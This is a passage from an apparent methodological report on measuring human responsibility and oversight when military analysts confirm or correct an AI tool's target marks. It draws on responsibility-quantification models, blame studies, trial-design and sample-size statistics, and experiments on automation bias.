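Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of causal responsibility, which is what a person really contributes to the outcome, whatever their job description. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has an entropy of zero. Douer and Meyer take the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know everything the automation observed, concluded and chose. They divide it by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

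human share = H(outcome | automation) / H(outcome)

The share is 0 if the automation's output always determines the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the outcome is statistically independent of the automation.

Suppose the marking tool marks half of all vehicles as hostile and the analyst has the final say. The analyst departs from the tool equally often whether or not it has marked the vehicle. Half of the final answers are then also "hostile", so the uncertainty about the outcome is one bit. Once we know the tool's answer, the only thing left to find out is whether the analyst changed it. If the analyst does this with probability *p*, the remaining uncertainty is:

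H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.2, this is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.72.

| How often the analyst departs from the tool | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

The share is therefore not the percentage of answers that the analyst changes. It also shouldn't be read as a percentage of the blame.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon that needs an operator's approval. They assumed a rational operator who knows how good the automation is. When the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%, even though the operator had the final say. The share was higher when the operator and the designers disagreed about which errors were worse, because the operator then had a reason to rely less on the machine.

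The model ignores time, so it gives the same share whether a strike needs the operator's approval or goes ahead unless the operator objects. In the second case, a busy operator might not object in time. The model also assumes that behaviour is stable, which is unlikely over a long shift. Testers can partly address both problems by using trial logs to calculate the share separately for each version of the procedure and for the start and end of a shift.

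### Why the share needs an accuracy figure beside it

Random disagreement raises the score as much as good judgement does. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time and two analysts each change 5% of its answers. The first changes only wrong answers, which raises the team's accuracy to 95%, while the second changes answers at random, which lowers it to 86%. Both analysts score 0.29. An analyst who tossed a coin for every vehicle would score 1, and one who reversed every answer would score 0 because the tool's output would still determine the outcome.

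A low share is ambiguous too. An analyst who confirms every mark without looking scores 0, but so does one who inspects every mark and never finds a reason to change it. Evaluators can compare the measured share with the theoretical share of someone who makes the best use of the available information. If the theoretical share is high and the measured share is low, the analyst may be neglecting the job. If both are low, the analyst has little to contribute under that design.

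### When an inquiry has only one event to explain

An average over thousands of vehicles can't show how much one analyst contributed to the lorry driver's death. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) suggests two other measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person rather than the machine. The other scores how reasonable the decision was, given that information and the value of each possible result.

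In their example, a system flags an item as a real signal. On the system's evidence alone, the flag has a 72% chance of being right. The person's own observation puts the probability at 1%, and the two combined give 8%. The person rejects the item, which turns out to be real. By the first measure, the person supplied 79% of the information. But rejecting the item gets the top score for reasonableness, because it was the better choice at the time.

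The video of the lorry under trees gave no usable sign of an error, so the combined probability would be the same as the tool's, and the analyst's share of the information would be zero. Whether it was reasonable to confirm the mark depends on how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to miss an enemy, which someone has to decide.

The reasonableness score also depends on the units. In Douer and Meyer's example, dividing all the values by 100 would leave rejection as the better choice but raise the score for accepting the item from almost 0 to 0.85. An inquiry could use the method to organise its evidence, but shouldn't treat the score as a verdict.

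### Whether people know how much they contribute

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective, while a red or green square showed a computer's classification. The heights of intact and defective items overlapped, and the researchers made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap. Each student did 100 trials with a weak classification system and 100 with a strong one. They then rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

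| Student's task | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students who had the hard task and the strong system contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They would have done better by copying the system's answers. A second experiment, with 30 students, found nearly the same excess. An army that rewarded analysts for contributing a high share could therefore make the team perform worse.

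Felt contribution correlated closely with measured contribution (0.94) across the six combinations of person and system in the two experiments, but a correlation between group averages doesn't show that any one person's rating is reliable. The students' opinion of the system also affected their ratings more than their actual contribution did. If this holds for analysts, a persuasive sales briefing about the tool could change how much they think they contribute, even if they work as before.

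### Whether they feel responsible

The students rated how much they had relied on the system, which is different from feeling responsible for what happened. The 2026 experiment by Faas and colleagues came closer to measuring that feeling. In a preregistered study (the researchers published their plan in advance), 274 people watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, the drone got into trouble and the participant had a few seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

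People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

People offered only one action also made better decisions than the other groups, because the AI always left the correct action available. They could reject it but did so in only about 3% of decisions. Restricting choices may therefore both improve safety and weaken the operator's sense of responsibility.

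Participants rated a crash in the last video, which nobody could have prevented because the researchers had made every action fail. People with more options still felt more responsible for it. An army could probably raise its analysts' responsibility ratings in the same way, by adding a button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

Testers could adapt the statement to "I was responsible for the strike" and add matching statements about the commander, the programme office and the developer. Faas and colleagues also used an item on feeling disconnected from the task, which could help detect moral disengagement. As with the interviews, some analysts should answer before they learn what was in the lorry.

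Analysts who know what the army wants to hear may not answer honestly, so researchers also use indirect measures of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something oneself. One is temporal binding, in which people tend to judge the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* (Hayashida, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to study whether people feel less responsible when someone else acts with them.

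In the drone trial, a tone could sound a fraction of a second after each confirmation, and analysts would estimate the delay. If their estimates were longer with one version of the screen, they might be experiencing the confirmations less as their own actions, or they might just be paying less attention to the tone. Someone can also feel that they pressed a button without feeling answerable for a death several minutes later. The measure is better suited to comparing two screens than to assessing an individual analyst.

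### Whom outsiders would blame

Researchers often study blame using vignettes, which are short stories about an incident. They write several versions that differ in one detail and give each to a different random group. If blame differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, that detail is probably the reason.

Who gets blamed can depend on whether a person supervises the machine. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people judged the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Everyone else connected with the machine received more blame when it was autonomous. An army that adds a supervisor may therefore shift blame towards that person, even if they can do very little.

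People may still blame an operator even when they recognise that the operator lacked control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated the responsibility of a driver, a partly automated car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100. They also rated whether the driver could take control in time. They blamed the driver most, although they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

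Other studies show that the operator doesn't always get the most blame. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about drivers' mistakes and blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants, using stories about cars, medicine and military decisions. Blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether they were human. When one party received more blame, the other received less.

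These results are compatible if people see a supervisor's failure to step in as violating a norm. In that case, the wording of the army's procedures could affect how much people blame an analyst. If a procedure tells analysts to "verify every mark", any wrong mark would look as if the analyst had broken a rule.

People can also be blamed for being cautious. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which a drone pilot could launch a strike that might kill a child, or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. Testers should therefore include a version in which the analyst removes a mark and the vehicle turns out to be hostile.

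### Blame from people who watched

Observers can make less allowance than workers for how good a system is, even when they see the work instead of reading about it. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the rectangle task with 30 pairs of students, one working and the other watching every alert and result. With the strong system, workers rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7, while observers rated it at 3.1. With the weak system, workers rated it at 4.5 and observers at 4.2.

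Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, looked for the same pattern in an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors there alert the control room when a milk tank is empty and needs cleaning. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors gives a false alert. An operator who obeys it pumps detergent into the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. Checking a tank that really is empty costs 750 shekels in lost time.

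Even when an operator suspects a false alert, the tank is empty 99.8% of the time. Obeying then costs about 11 shekels on average and checking costs about 748, so a rational operator always obeys and has a causal share of zero. The researchers described a case in which an operator obeyed an alert and ruined a full tank, then asked five employees who was responsible. One employee, who worked as a control-room operator, assigned the operator in the story little responsibility, but the other four held them fully or almost fully responsible. In another story, the operator checked a genuine alert and delayed production, and three of the five held the operator responsible for the loss.

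Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal, and the managers may have had a point, even though this looks like a moral crumple zone. In the first story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts about four hours. The 99.8% figure covers every occasion when an operator has doubts, but a false alert is much more likely when the tank has just been filled, and the operator could have found that out by calling the supervisor. It may therefore have been reasonable to expect more of the operator that morning, even though their average share was zero.

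### Whether lay people predict an inquiry

An army cares about blame from the public, but an operator's career or freedom may depend on military investigators or a court. Investigators can spend months examining logs and interviewing witnesses, while people reading a vignette judge blame in minutes. Criminal cases also require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil cases generally require only that a claim is more likely true than not. An average blame rating of 70 out of 100 doesn't correspond to either standard.

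Devitt cites Neta Crawford's observation that militaries typically blame disproportionate harm to civilians on individuals rather than processes. If so, an inquiry could be harder on the analyst than the public would be. *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024) studied how an outsider such as an auditor assigns responsibility, but its participants were university students.

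It would be better to give the same case file to military lawyers and officers who have run investigations, and see where they disagree with the public, than to treat lay ratings as a forecast of a verdict. There may be too few of these experts for precise averages, but their reasons would be useful. If several officers say that the analyst "should have checked the video", the army will know that these officers don't realise the video was useless.

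### How the numbers reveal a moral crumple zone

For the marking tool, testers could write two versions of the strike that kills the lorry driver, one with the lorry in the open and one with it under trees. Everything else stays the same, including the analyst's confirmation. Readers rate from 0 to 100 how much they blame the analyst, the commander, the programme office and the developer, with a separate rating for each. Readers can only blame those listed, and Faas and colleagues acknowledge that their own study left out the operator's organisation.

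The table combines these invented ratings for responsibility and blame with the earlier figures for Design B. The shares assume that the tool marks half the vehicles in each setting and that analysts change both kinds of answer equally often.

| Measure | Open ground | Under trees |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's causal share | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy gained over the tool alone | 6.6 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
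| Tool's errors that analysts catch | 90% | 10% |
| Responsibility analysts feel for a missed error (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Blame that outsiders give the analyst (0 to 100) | 70 | 66 |

The measures have different units, so testers can't subtract one from another, but they can compare how each changes between the columns. Under trees, the analyst's share falls by almost half and the catch rate falls sharply, but blame falls by only four points. Outsiders would blame analysts almost as much for errors they can hardly ever catch as for errors they usually catch, which is a moral crumple zone. The analysts feel almost equally responsible in both settings, so they might accept the blame and suffer for it.

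If analysts rated their responsibility at 2 over open ground, where they can catch most errors, the likely problem would be moral disengagement. If they caught few errors there despite a clear view and enough time, it might be fair to blame them.

The causal share would be misleading without the rows below it. Under trees, analysts change only 35 of the 1,000 answers, and ten of those changes are mistakes, so their role there is less useful than a share of 0.22 might suggest.

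Testers could then try a third version of the story, adding that the army's own trial had found the problem with trees and that a named official had accepted it. If readers shift blame from the analyst to the official, the army should make sure that investigators in any future inquiry automatically receive the finding. If readers still blame the analyst, better records won't be enough to protect the analyst, and the army has a stronger reason to pay for the second sensor or stop using the tool in woodland.

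## Choosing operators, scenarios and sample sizes for the trial

The share of an AI tool's errors that an analyst catches depends on the analyst and the test scenarios as well as the tool. Hand-picked analysts who expect mistakes might catch 90% of the errors, while ordinary analysts on a quiet night might catch far fewer. If an army bases its standards on the hand-picked group, it will blame ordinary analysts for failing to meet them.

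### Who takes part

The DoD (2024) requires trained operators in operational tests and allows the manufacturer's staff to take part only as far as they would in real missions. The engineers who built the marking tool know where it fails, so they would know when to press "cannot tell".

Handpicked crews can also make the trial unrepresentative, because a unit that has to supply analysts may send its best people or whoever it can spare. Testers can avoid this by drawing names at random from the units that will receive the tool. The group should include newly qualified analysts if they will use the tool in service, because the procedures will give them the same duties as everyone else.

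Participants should take the course that the army plans to give its analysts, at its planned length. If the testers warn them about trees and the course doesn't, the trial will test people who are better informed than the analysts in the field.

Commanders are participants too, and a trial can easily end up with only one. If a single major works with all 12 analysts and welcomes corrections, testers will learn little about analysts who serve under someone less patient. Testers should use several commanders, who outrank the analysts by as much as they would in a real headquarters.

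### Where to hold the trial

| Setting | What it can show about responsibility | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | Whether people agree on who must check, who can stop a strike and who would answer for it | Whether anyone would notice an error or act in time |
| Simulation | Whether analysts catch errors, whether corrections arrive in time and when a decision stops feeling like theirs | The fatigue, noise and competing duties of a real headquarters |
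| Live exercise | Whether the arrangement survives rank, tiredness, bad radio links and other work | Exact repetition, since the same event rarely happens twice |

A table-top exercise needs no working tool and can be done in an afternoon. Testers could describe an approved strike that has to be stopped, and ask the analyst and the commander each to write down who would call it off. If each names the other, the testers have found a fault in how the team divides responsibility.

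A person can also play the part of the AI. *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* (Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023), a review of 110 articles, describes experiments in which trained people secretly act as the artificial teammate. An army could use this method to try out a "cannot tell" button before engineers build it. The method wouldn't give a reliable catch rate, because a person pretending to be a vision algorithm won't make the algorithm's mistakes.

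*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes three dimensions of research testbeds that testers can use to choose a simulator: how much the team members depend on each other, how closely the task resembles the real one, and how sophisticated the AI can be. Testing a specific product for a specific job may require a simulator that is high on all three. If an analyst works alone and sorts marks that aren't passed to anyone, the simulator is low on the first dimension and can't reveal a correction that reaches the commander too late.

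Testers can also mix real and simulated settings. The Department of Defense's manual calls for "live, virtual, constructive" environments, partly to cover rare and dangerous conditions. Live means real people with real equipment, virtual means real people with simulated equipment, and constructive means both are simulated. In the drone example, a real drone could film soldiers driving lorries around a training area while a computer adds an enemy column and a simulated missile.

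Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, suggest treating systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly like junior doctors. The military would first field the least risky function under supervision, and the system would record what it would have done with the riskier ones. The marking tool could also run silently during an exercise, but this would test only the algorithm, because the analyst would never see the marks.

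### Trying out designs on simulated people

Simulated operators could help with the shortage of participants, but Helmer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet do this kind of modelling in a validated way.

A simulated analyst may still help testers choose which designs to try on real ones. Singh and Szajnfarber propose a test regime along these lines. They want testers to treat the arrangement of people and AI as part of the system under test, and to compare several arrangements in simulation. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, lists what the simulation needs:

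- a diagram of the work, with the tasks that either a person or the AI could do
- estimates of how well each would do them
- the range of conditions that the team may meet
- assumptions about how the people and the AI will interact

The testers run each arrangement many times, look at the trade-off between speed and risk, and check whether the ranking holds when conditions change. They then test the best arrangements in trials with people. For the marking tool, the army could compare requiring the analyst to confirm every mark, accepting any mark the analyst doesn't challenge, and leaving woodland entirely to the analyst.

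The evidence for this regime comes from the simulated vehicle on the mined road network. Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* reports results from an early version, in which the AI needed one minute to assess a stretch of road and a human expert needed 30. The AI alone crossed the map in 75.6 minutes on average and hit 0.26 mines per run. A combination of human and AI took 101.8 minutes and hit none.

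The combination was faster than humans alone, whether their time was 137 minutes or 212 (the slides give both figures). Its perfect safety record is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated human expert never led the vehicle onto a mine either.

In the later version, some arrangements were also sensitive to changes in trust. The differences between arrangements were statistically significant, but this means little in a simulation, because researchers can make almost any difference significant by running the simulation more times. The size of the difference matters more, as does whether it holds under other assumptions about the people.

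An army could therefore vary the simulated analyst's catch rate from, say, 50% to 90%. If one arrangement does worst at every rate, the army needn't use scarce participants to test it. If the best arrangement changes at around 70%, the army should measure real analysts' catch rate before it chooses. Simulation could also expose some responsibility risks, such as marks that arrive faster than anyone could check them. It can't show whether analysts feel answerable for a strike, because the simulated analyst is a set of rules.

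### Which scenarios to include

A routine scenario could be two or three hours of farm traffic with almost nothing that needs a closer look. In an overloaded one, ten marks might arrive each minute for 20 minutes, so that testers can see which checks the analysts drop first. An ambiguous scenario might show a lorry half hidden by trees, so that nobody can know the right answer at the time. The testers want to see whether analysts press "cannot tell" and how the commander reacts when they do.

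Other scenarios contain inserted errors that an attentive analyst could catch. A few errors that nobody should be able to catch are also worth adding. If analysts report those too, the edited footage probably contains an accidental clue, or someone has told the analysts about the errors.

The Department of Defense's manual also has testers evaluate whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. For example, the tool might suddenly start marking every tractor after a dust storm. Hidalgo and colleagues say brief disruptions are also easy to add. Testers could freeze the video for 20 seconds just after the commander approves a strike and see whether anyone asks for a delay.

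Hidalgo and colleagues also observe that experimenters often change several features of a task at once. If the busy scenario is also the wooded one and analysts miss more errors in it, testers can't tell whether trees or time pressure caused the misses. They need all four combinations: open and quiet, open and busy, wooded and quiet, and wooded and busy.

### How often the tool should be wrong

People search differently when the thing they are looking for is common, which is a problem for testers, who like to insert many errors because each one provides data. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained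 radiologists and airport screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that the real rate of targets in both jobs is well below 1%.

These studies concern rare objects, whereas the analyst is looking for rare mistakes by a machine. Analysts probably also miss more of these mistakes when they are rare, given how poorly people watch reliable automation. If so, a trial in which the machine often makes mistakes would make analysts look more watchful than they will be in service.

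Including more tool errors in the trial than analysts would see in the field could also make them seem too suspicious of the tool. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), false alarms rose and misses fell as targets became more common. In the drone trial, a false alarm would be an analyst overturning a correct answer from the tool. Telling analysts that errors will be rarer in the field may not fix this, because expectations from experience and from instructions affect search differently, according to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*.

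The safest rule is to match the trial's error rate to the rate in service. Design B's algorithm is wrong about 8% of the time over open ground, so an analyst who checks 60 vehicles an hour would meet about five errors in that time. The testers should make sure that exactly five of that hour's answers are wrong. If they leave the tool's own errors in the footage and insert five more, they roughly double the rate.

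The trial takes longer as tools improve. If a tool is right 99% of the time, five errors require 500 vehicles, or more than eight hours at the same pace. It would be better to recruit more analysts and show each of them fewer errors than to squeeze all five into one hour. However, an army that plans to keep inserting errors after deployment to keep its analysts alert can use the same higher error rate in its trial, because that is what the analysts will experience.

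Some errors are also harder to spot than others. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted wrong scores in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the wrong scores overall, including 55% of those off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. A trial that relies on obvious errors, such as a school bus marked as a tank, will overstate how well analysts catch the tool's mistakes. The mix of obvious and subtle errors should match what the tool produced in developmental testing.

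The same experts often recognised a bad score without changing their own rating. Testers should record separately whether the analyst noticed an error and whether they corrected it, because an error the analyst notices but doesn't correct can still harm the lorry driver.

### Free play

A list of scenarios covers only what its designers thought of. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems warns that opaque AI components can perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. Porter and colleagues want people and autonomous systems to work together in tests so that unexpected behaviour can emerge.

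In free play, testers give the team a mission and let it use the equipment as it likes while an opposing team tries to defeat it. The analysts might press "cannot tell" on every awkward case so that the commander has to decide. The commander might ask for a screen of their own and begin approving strikes before the analyst has finished. The opposing team might park its vehicles among civilian lorries because it has noticed that the tool marks them all.

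All of these change who controls the decision, and none would appear in the army's table of tasks. But free-play sessions all differ, so they can't provide a fair comparison between designs and work best before the main trial. If the commander's extra screen turns out to be a problem, the testers can write a scenario around it and run it with every team.

### What 60 catches out of 60 would prove

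Suppose 12 analysts each face five inserted errors over open ground in the last hour of a shift, and they catch all 60. The observed miss rate is zero, but analysts who occasionally miss an error could also catch all 60. Testers need to know how high the true miss rate could be before this result would be very unlikely.

If the true miss rate is *p* and every result is independent, the chance of 60 catches in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. For a miss rate of 1%, this is 55%, so a perfect score wouldn't be surprising at all. For 5%, it is only 4.6%. By convention, testers rule out any miss rate that would give a perfect score less than 5% of the time:

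(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

With 95% confidence, the miss rate is no higher than about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of results roughly gives this upper limit.

The 60 results aren't independent because each analyst contributes five. Some analysts are more careful than others, so someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the next. A second result from the same analyst therefore adds less information than a result from someone new.

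Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if one person's results have nothing more in common than those of strangers, and 1 if each person either catches everything or misses everything. Suppose it is 0.3. A standard correction divides the number of results by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (errors per person − 1) × correlation = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

The 60 results then give only as much information as about 27 independent ones (60 / 2.2). Using 27 instead of 60 in the earlier calculation raises the bound to about 10%.

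The value of 0.3 is an assumption that the trial can't check. Nobody missed anything, so the results contain no differences between analysts from which to estimate a correlation. A value of 0.1 would give a bound of about 7%, and 0.6 would give about 16%. Testers should choose the value before the trial, from a pilot or a similar task in which people made mistakes, and publish the bound for several values.

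More analysts help much more than more errors per analyst:

| Analysts | Errors each | Total results | Worth, at a correlation of 0.3 | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 27 | 10% |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 36 | 8% |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 55 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 5% |

All these figures assume no misses. Even if the results were independent, one miss among the 60 would raise the bound from about 5% to about 8%.

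If all 12 analysts see clips with the same five errors, those errors may happen to be easy ones, and the calculation doesn't allow for this. Testers should draw each analyst's errors from a large pool and withhold the clips from the developers, as the Department of Defense's manual requires for the data in independent tests.

A tester may then claim, with 95% confidence, that similar analysts miss no more than about 10% of similar errors over open ground in the last hour of a shift, if the correlation is no higher than 0.3. The tester may not claim that analysts catch every error or that the result applies to woodland. The tester also cannot certify any individual analyst, because by the same calculation, someone who catches five out of five errors could still have a true miss rate of up to 45%.

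The army required a catch rate of at least 90%. The unrounded upper bound on the miss rate is 10.4%, so even a perfect score would narrowly fail to prove that the analysts meet the requirement. The army has to decide in advance whether the observed catch rate must be at least 90%, or whether it needs 95% confidence that the true rate is that high. The second requirement is much stricter and applies separately to each type of terrain.

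### Comparing work with and without the tool

To find out what the tool changes, testers need to see the same kind of work done without it. They can have each analyst work both with and without the tool, or give it to one group and not to another.

When each analyst works both with and without the tool, differences in skill largely cancel out and the trial needs fewer people. Suppose the correlation between analysts' overall scores with and without the tool is 0.5 (a different quantity from the 0.3 above). Comparing 12 analysts with themselves is then about as precise as comparing two separate groups of 24 analysts each.

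The drawback is that the first session affects the second, because analysts improve with practice and also get tired. Half of them should therefore start with the tool and half without it, with different clips of similar difficulty in each session. Varying the order doesn't remove every effect, because an analyst who has just spent an hour with the tool may keep looking only where it tends to place marks, while one who starts without it has no such habit to carry over.

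Measures of responsibility are especially vulnerable because someone who rates how far a strike felt like their own decision, first without the tool and then with it, can guess what the testers are looking for. Separate groups are safer for these ratings, while catch rates suit a design in which everyone works both with and without the tool. If the army can afford only one trial, testers can have everyone do both but compare responsibility ratings only from each person's first session. With only six people on each side, that comparison would detect only a large difference.

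Testers might add a third condition, in which analysts search the video before the marks appear. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this order with a computer aid for reading mammograms. People missed fewer targets overall than when the computer's cues appeared from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to use the aid, few did. Searching first might also help drone analysts feel that the decision is their own, but they may not have time for this in a fast-moving operation.

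### Protecting the people in the trial

An ethics committee should review the trial before recruitment begins, because footage of a dying man can distress an analyst. This applies even if the army classes the trial as an equipment test rather than research.

Soldiers may find it hard to refuse an invitation from a superior, so someone outside the chain of command should recruit them, and their commanders should not learn who declined. The soldiers who decline may be those whom a real strike has already harmed, and the trial would then underestimate distress. The army has to accept and report that bias, because pressing those soldiers to take part could harm them again.

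The scenes should be no more distressing than the research question requires. Crates of fruit are enough to test whether an analyst notices that a lorry is civilian, so the scene doesn't need to show the driver's body. The army should separately justify any study of how analysts react to the aftermath of a strike. Participants should be able to stop at any time without giving a reason, and a clinician who doesn't report to their commander should be available during the trial and in the following weeks.

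Planting errors involves some concealment. Testers can tell participants that the tool makes mistakes and that some of the footage is staged, without saying when an error will appear. Afterwards they should explain which errors they planted, so that nobody leaves believing they failed an easy task. They should never let participants think a simulated strike is real. That would make reactions more lifelike, but it could cause the injury the army is trying to prevent.

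Participants who know that nobody will die may behave differently from analysts in a war. Real stakes could make analysts check more carefully, but they could also lead an analyst whose own side is under fire to confirm a doubtful mark quickly.

Failures in a simulation are therefore more likely to recur in the field than successes are. If the video shows nothing wrong with a mark under trees, or a correction takes 11 seconds to send, taking the task more seriously won't fix the problem. An analyst who calmly withdraws a mark in a simulator has shown only that the screen and the procedure allow it.

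## What experiments on military decisions with AI have found

Few researchers have run trials like this with military participants, and the results differ. Trainee officers in Australia appeared to ignore an AI's labels when they decided whether to shoot. In an American experiment, people changed their minds about whom to kill because a robot disagreed with them at random. Differences in how the two experiments were designed probably explain much of the contrast.

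### Australian cadets and the AI's labels

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the simulated shooting task mentioned earlier with 81 officer cadets, only four of whom had combat experience. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or passed friendly troops, and could fire a remote weapon only after positively identifying hostile intent. In half of the full set of clips the stranger produced a rifle or another gun, and in the other half a camera or a phone. The AI labels were correct in a third of the clips, wrong in a third and absent in the rest.

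The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. After testing 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed labels. They darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 cadets, and the labels still made no significant difference.

| Share of decisions that were right | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
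| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper gives these percentages for one of its two series of clips, but they average out at its accuracy for all clips, so they probably cover both.)

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Each percentage for clear footage is based on 216 decisions. If the decisions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of correct labels over wrong ones is about −5 to +11 percentage points for clear footage and about −15 to +9 for blurred footage.

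A bigger problem is that half of the labels were wrong. When there are only two possible answers, a label that is right half the time gives the viewer no information, so the cadets were sensible to ignore it. The researchers had also warned them that labels could be wrong (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. The researchers suggest making the AI right 80% of the time in future experiments. This is another reason to match the AI's error rate in a trial to its error rate in service.

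A 2023 pilot study suggested that labels somewhat influence moral decisions. A later experiment, which controlled the differences between clips more carefully, did not confirm the effect. Armies should therefore be cautious about redesigning a screen based on a single pilot study.

### Whom the cadets shot

The cadets made most of their mistakes in the series where the stranger carried either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated how often cadets would decide correctly about someone in military clothing with a wrong label. In clear footage, they would be right 94% of the time if the person had a rifle but only 32% if the person had the camera. About two in three cadets would therefore shoot the person with the camera, rising to four in five in blurred footage. A correct label would raise the 32% only to about 35%.

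The paper nevertheless concludes that the cadets hesitated to shoot. It reports that, in clear footage, they were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. If half of the clips showed a weapon, overall accuracy would be 82.5%, but the paper reports 77.6%. The caption of the relevant chart suggests instead that 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were. Those figures match the reported accuracy if the cadets fired in about 68% of the clips, although only half showed a weapon. On that reading, the cadets were too quick to shoot, and an army that relied on the paper's conclusion might train its gunners to hesitate less.

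The cadets usually felt sure of their decisions, even the wrong ones, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. With blurred footage, they said in 45.2% of their responses about wrong labels that the label had harmed their decision, yet they were no less accurate with wrong labels than with no labels. Testers who only asked cadets about the labels would have reached a different conclusion from the one the recorded shots support.

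Dobos and colleagues point out that both supporters and critics of military AI usually assume soldiers will take its advice into account. Soldiers who disregard good advice are also a risk, and this affects who should answer for a mistake. If the AI correctly labels an object as a camera and a gunner still shoots the person holding it, the gunner can hardly blame the AI. But an army that had trained its gunners to expect bad labels would share the responsibility.

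The experiment did not measure how responsible the cadets felt. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues want future studies to raise the stakes and test whether people then use the AI to shed some of their moral responsibility.

### People who followed bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's judgement more weight than it deserves. It can lead an analyst to confirm the tool's wrong mark on the civilian lorry, or to miss a tank because the tool hadn't marked it. The errors inserted in a trial should therefore include missing marks as well as wrong ones.

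Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a strong form of the bias in two experiments. Participants judged whether the people in ambiguous images were enemy combatants or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed. The robot disagreed at random, but participants still reversed their judgements in most of the cases where it did. The results were the same whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Participants trusted the most human-like virtual robot slightly more than the least human-like one.

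These participants were not soldiers, and their visual task was harder than the Australian cadets'. The robot also contradicted them after they had answered, which is a more direct challenge than a label that is on the screen from the start. Testers of the marking tool should try both arrangements on difficult footage, because an analyst who corrects the tool's first mark may still back down if the tool then flags the correction as wrong.

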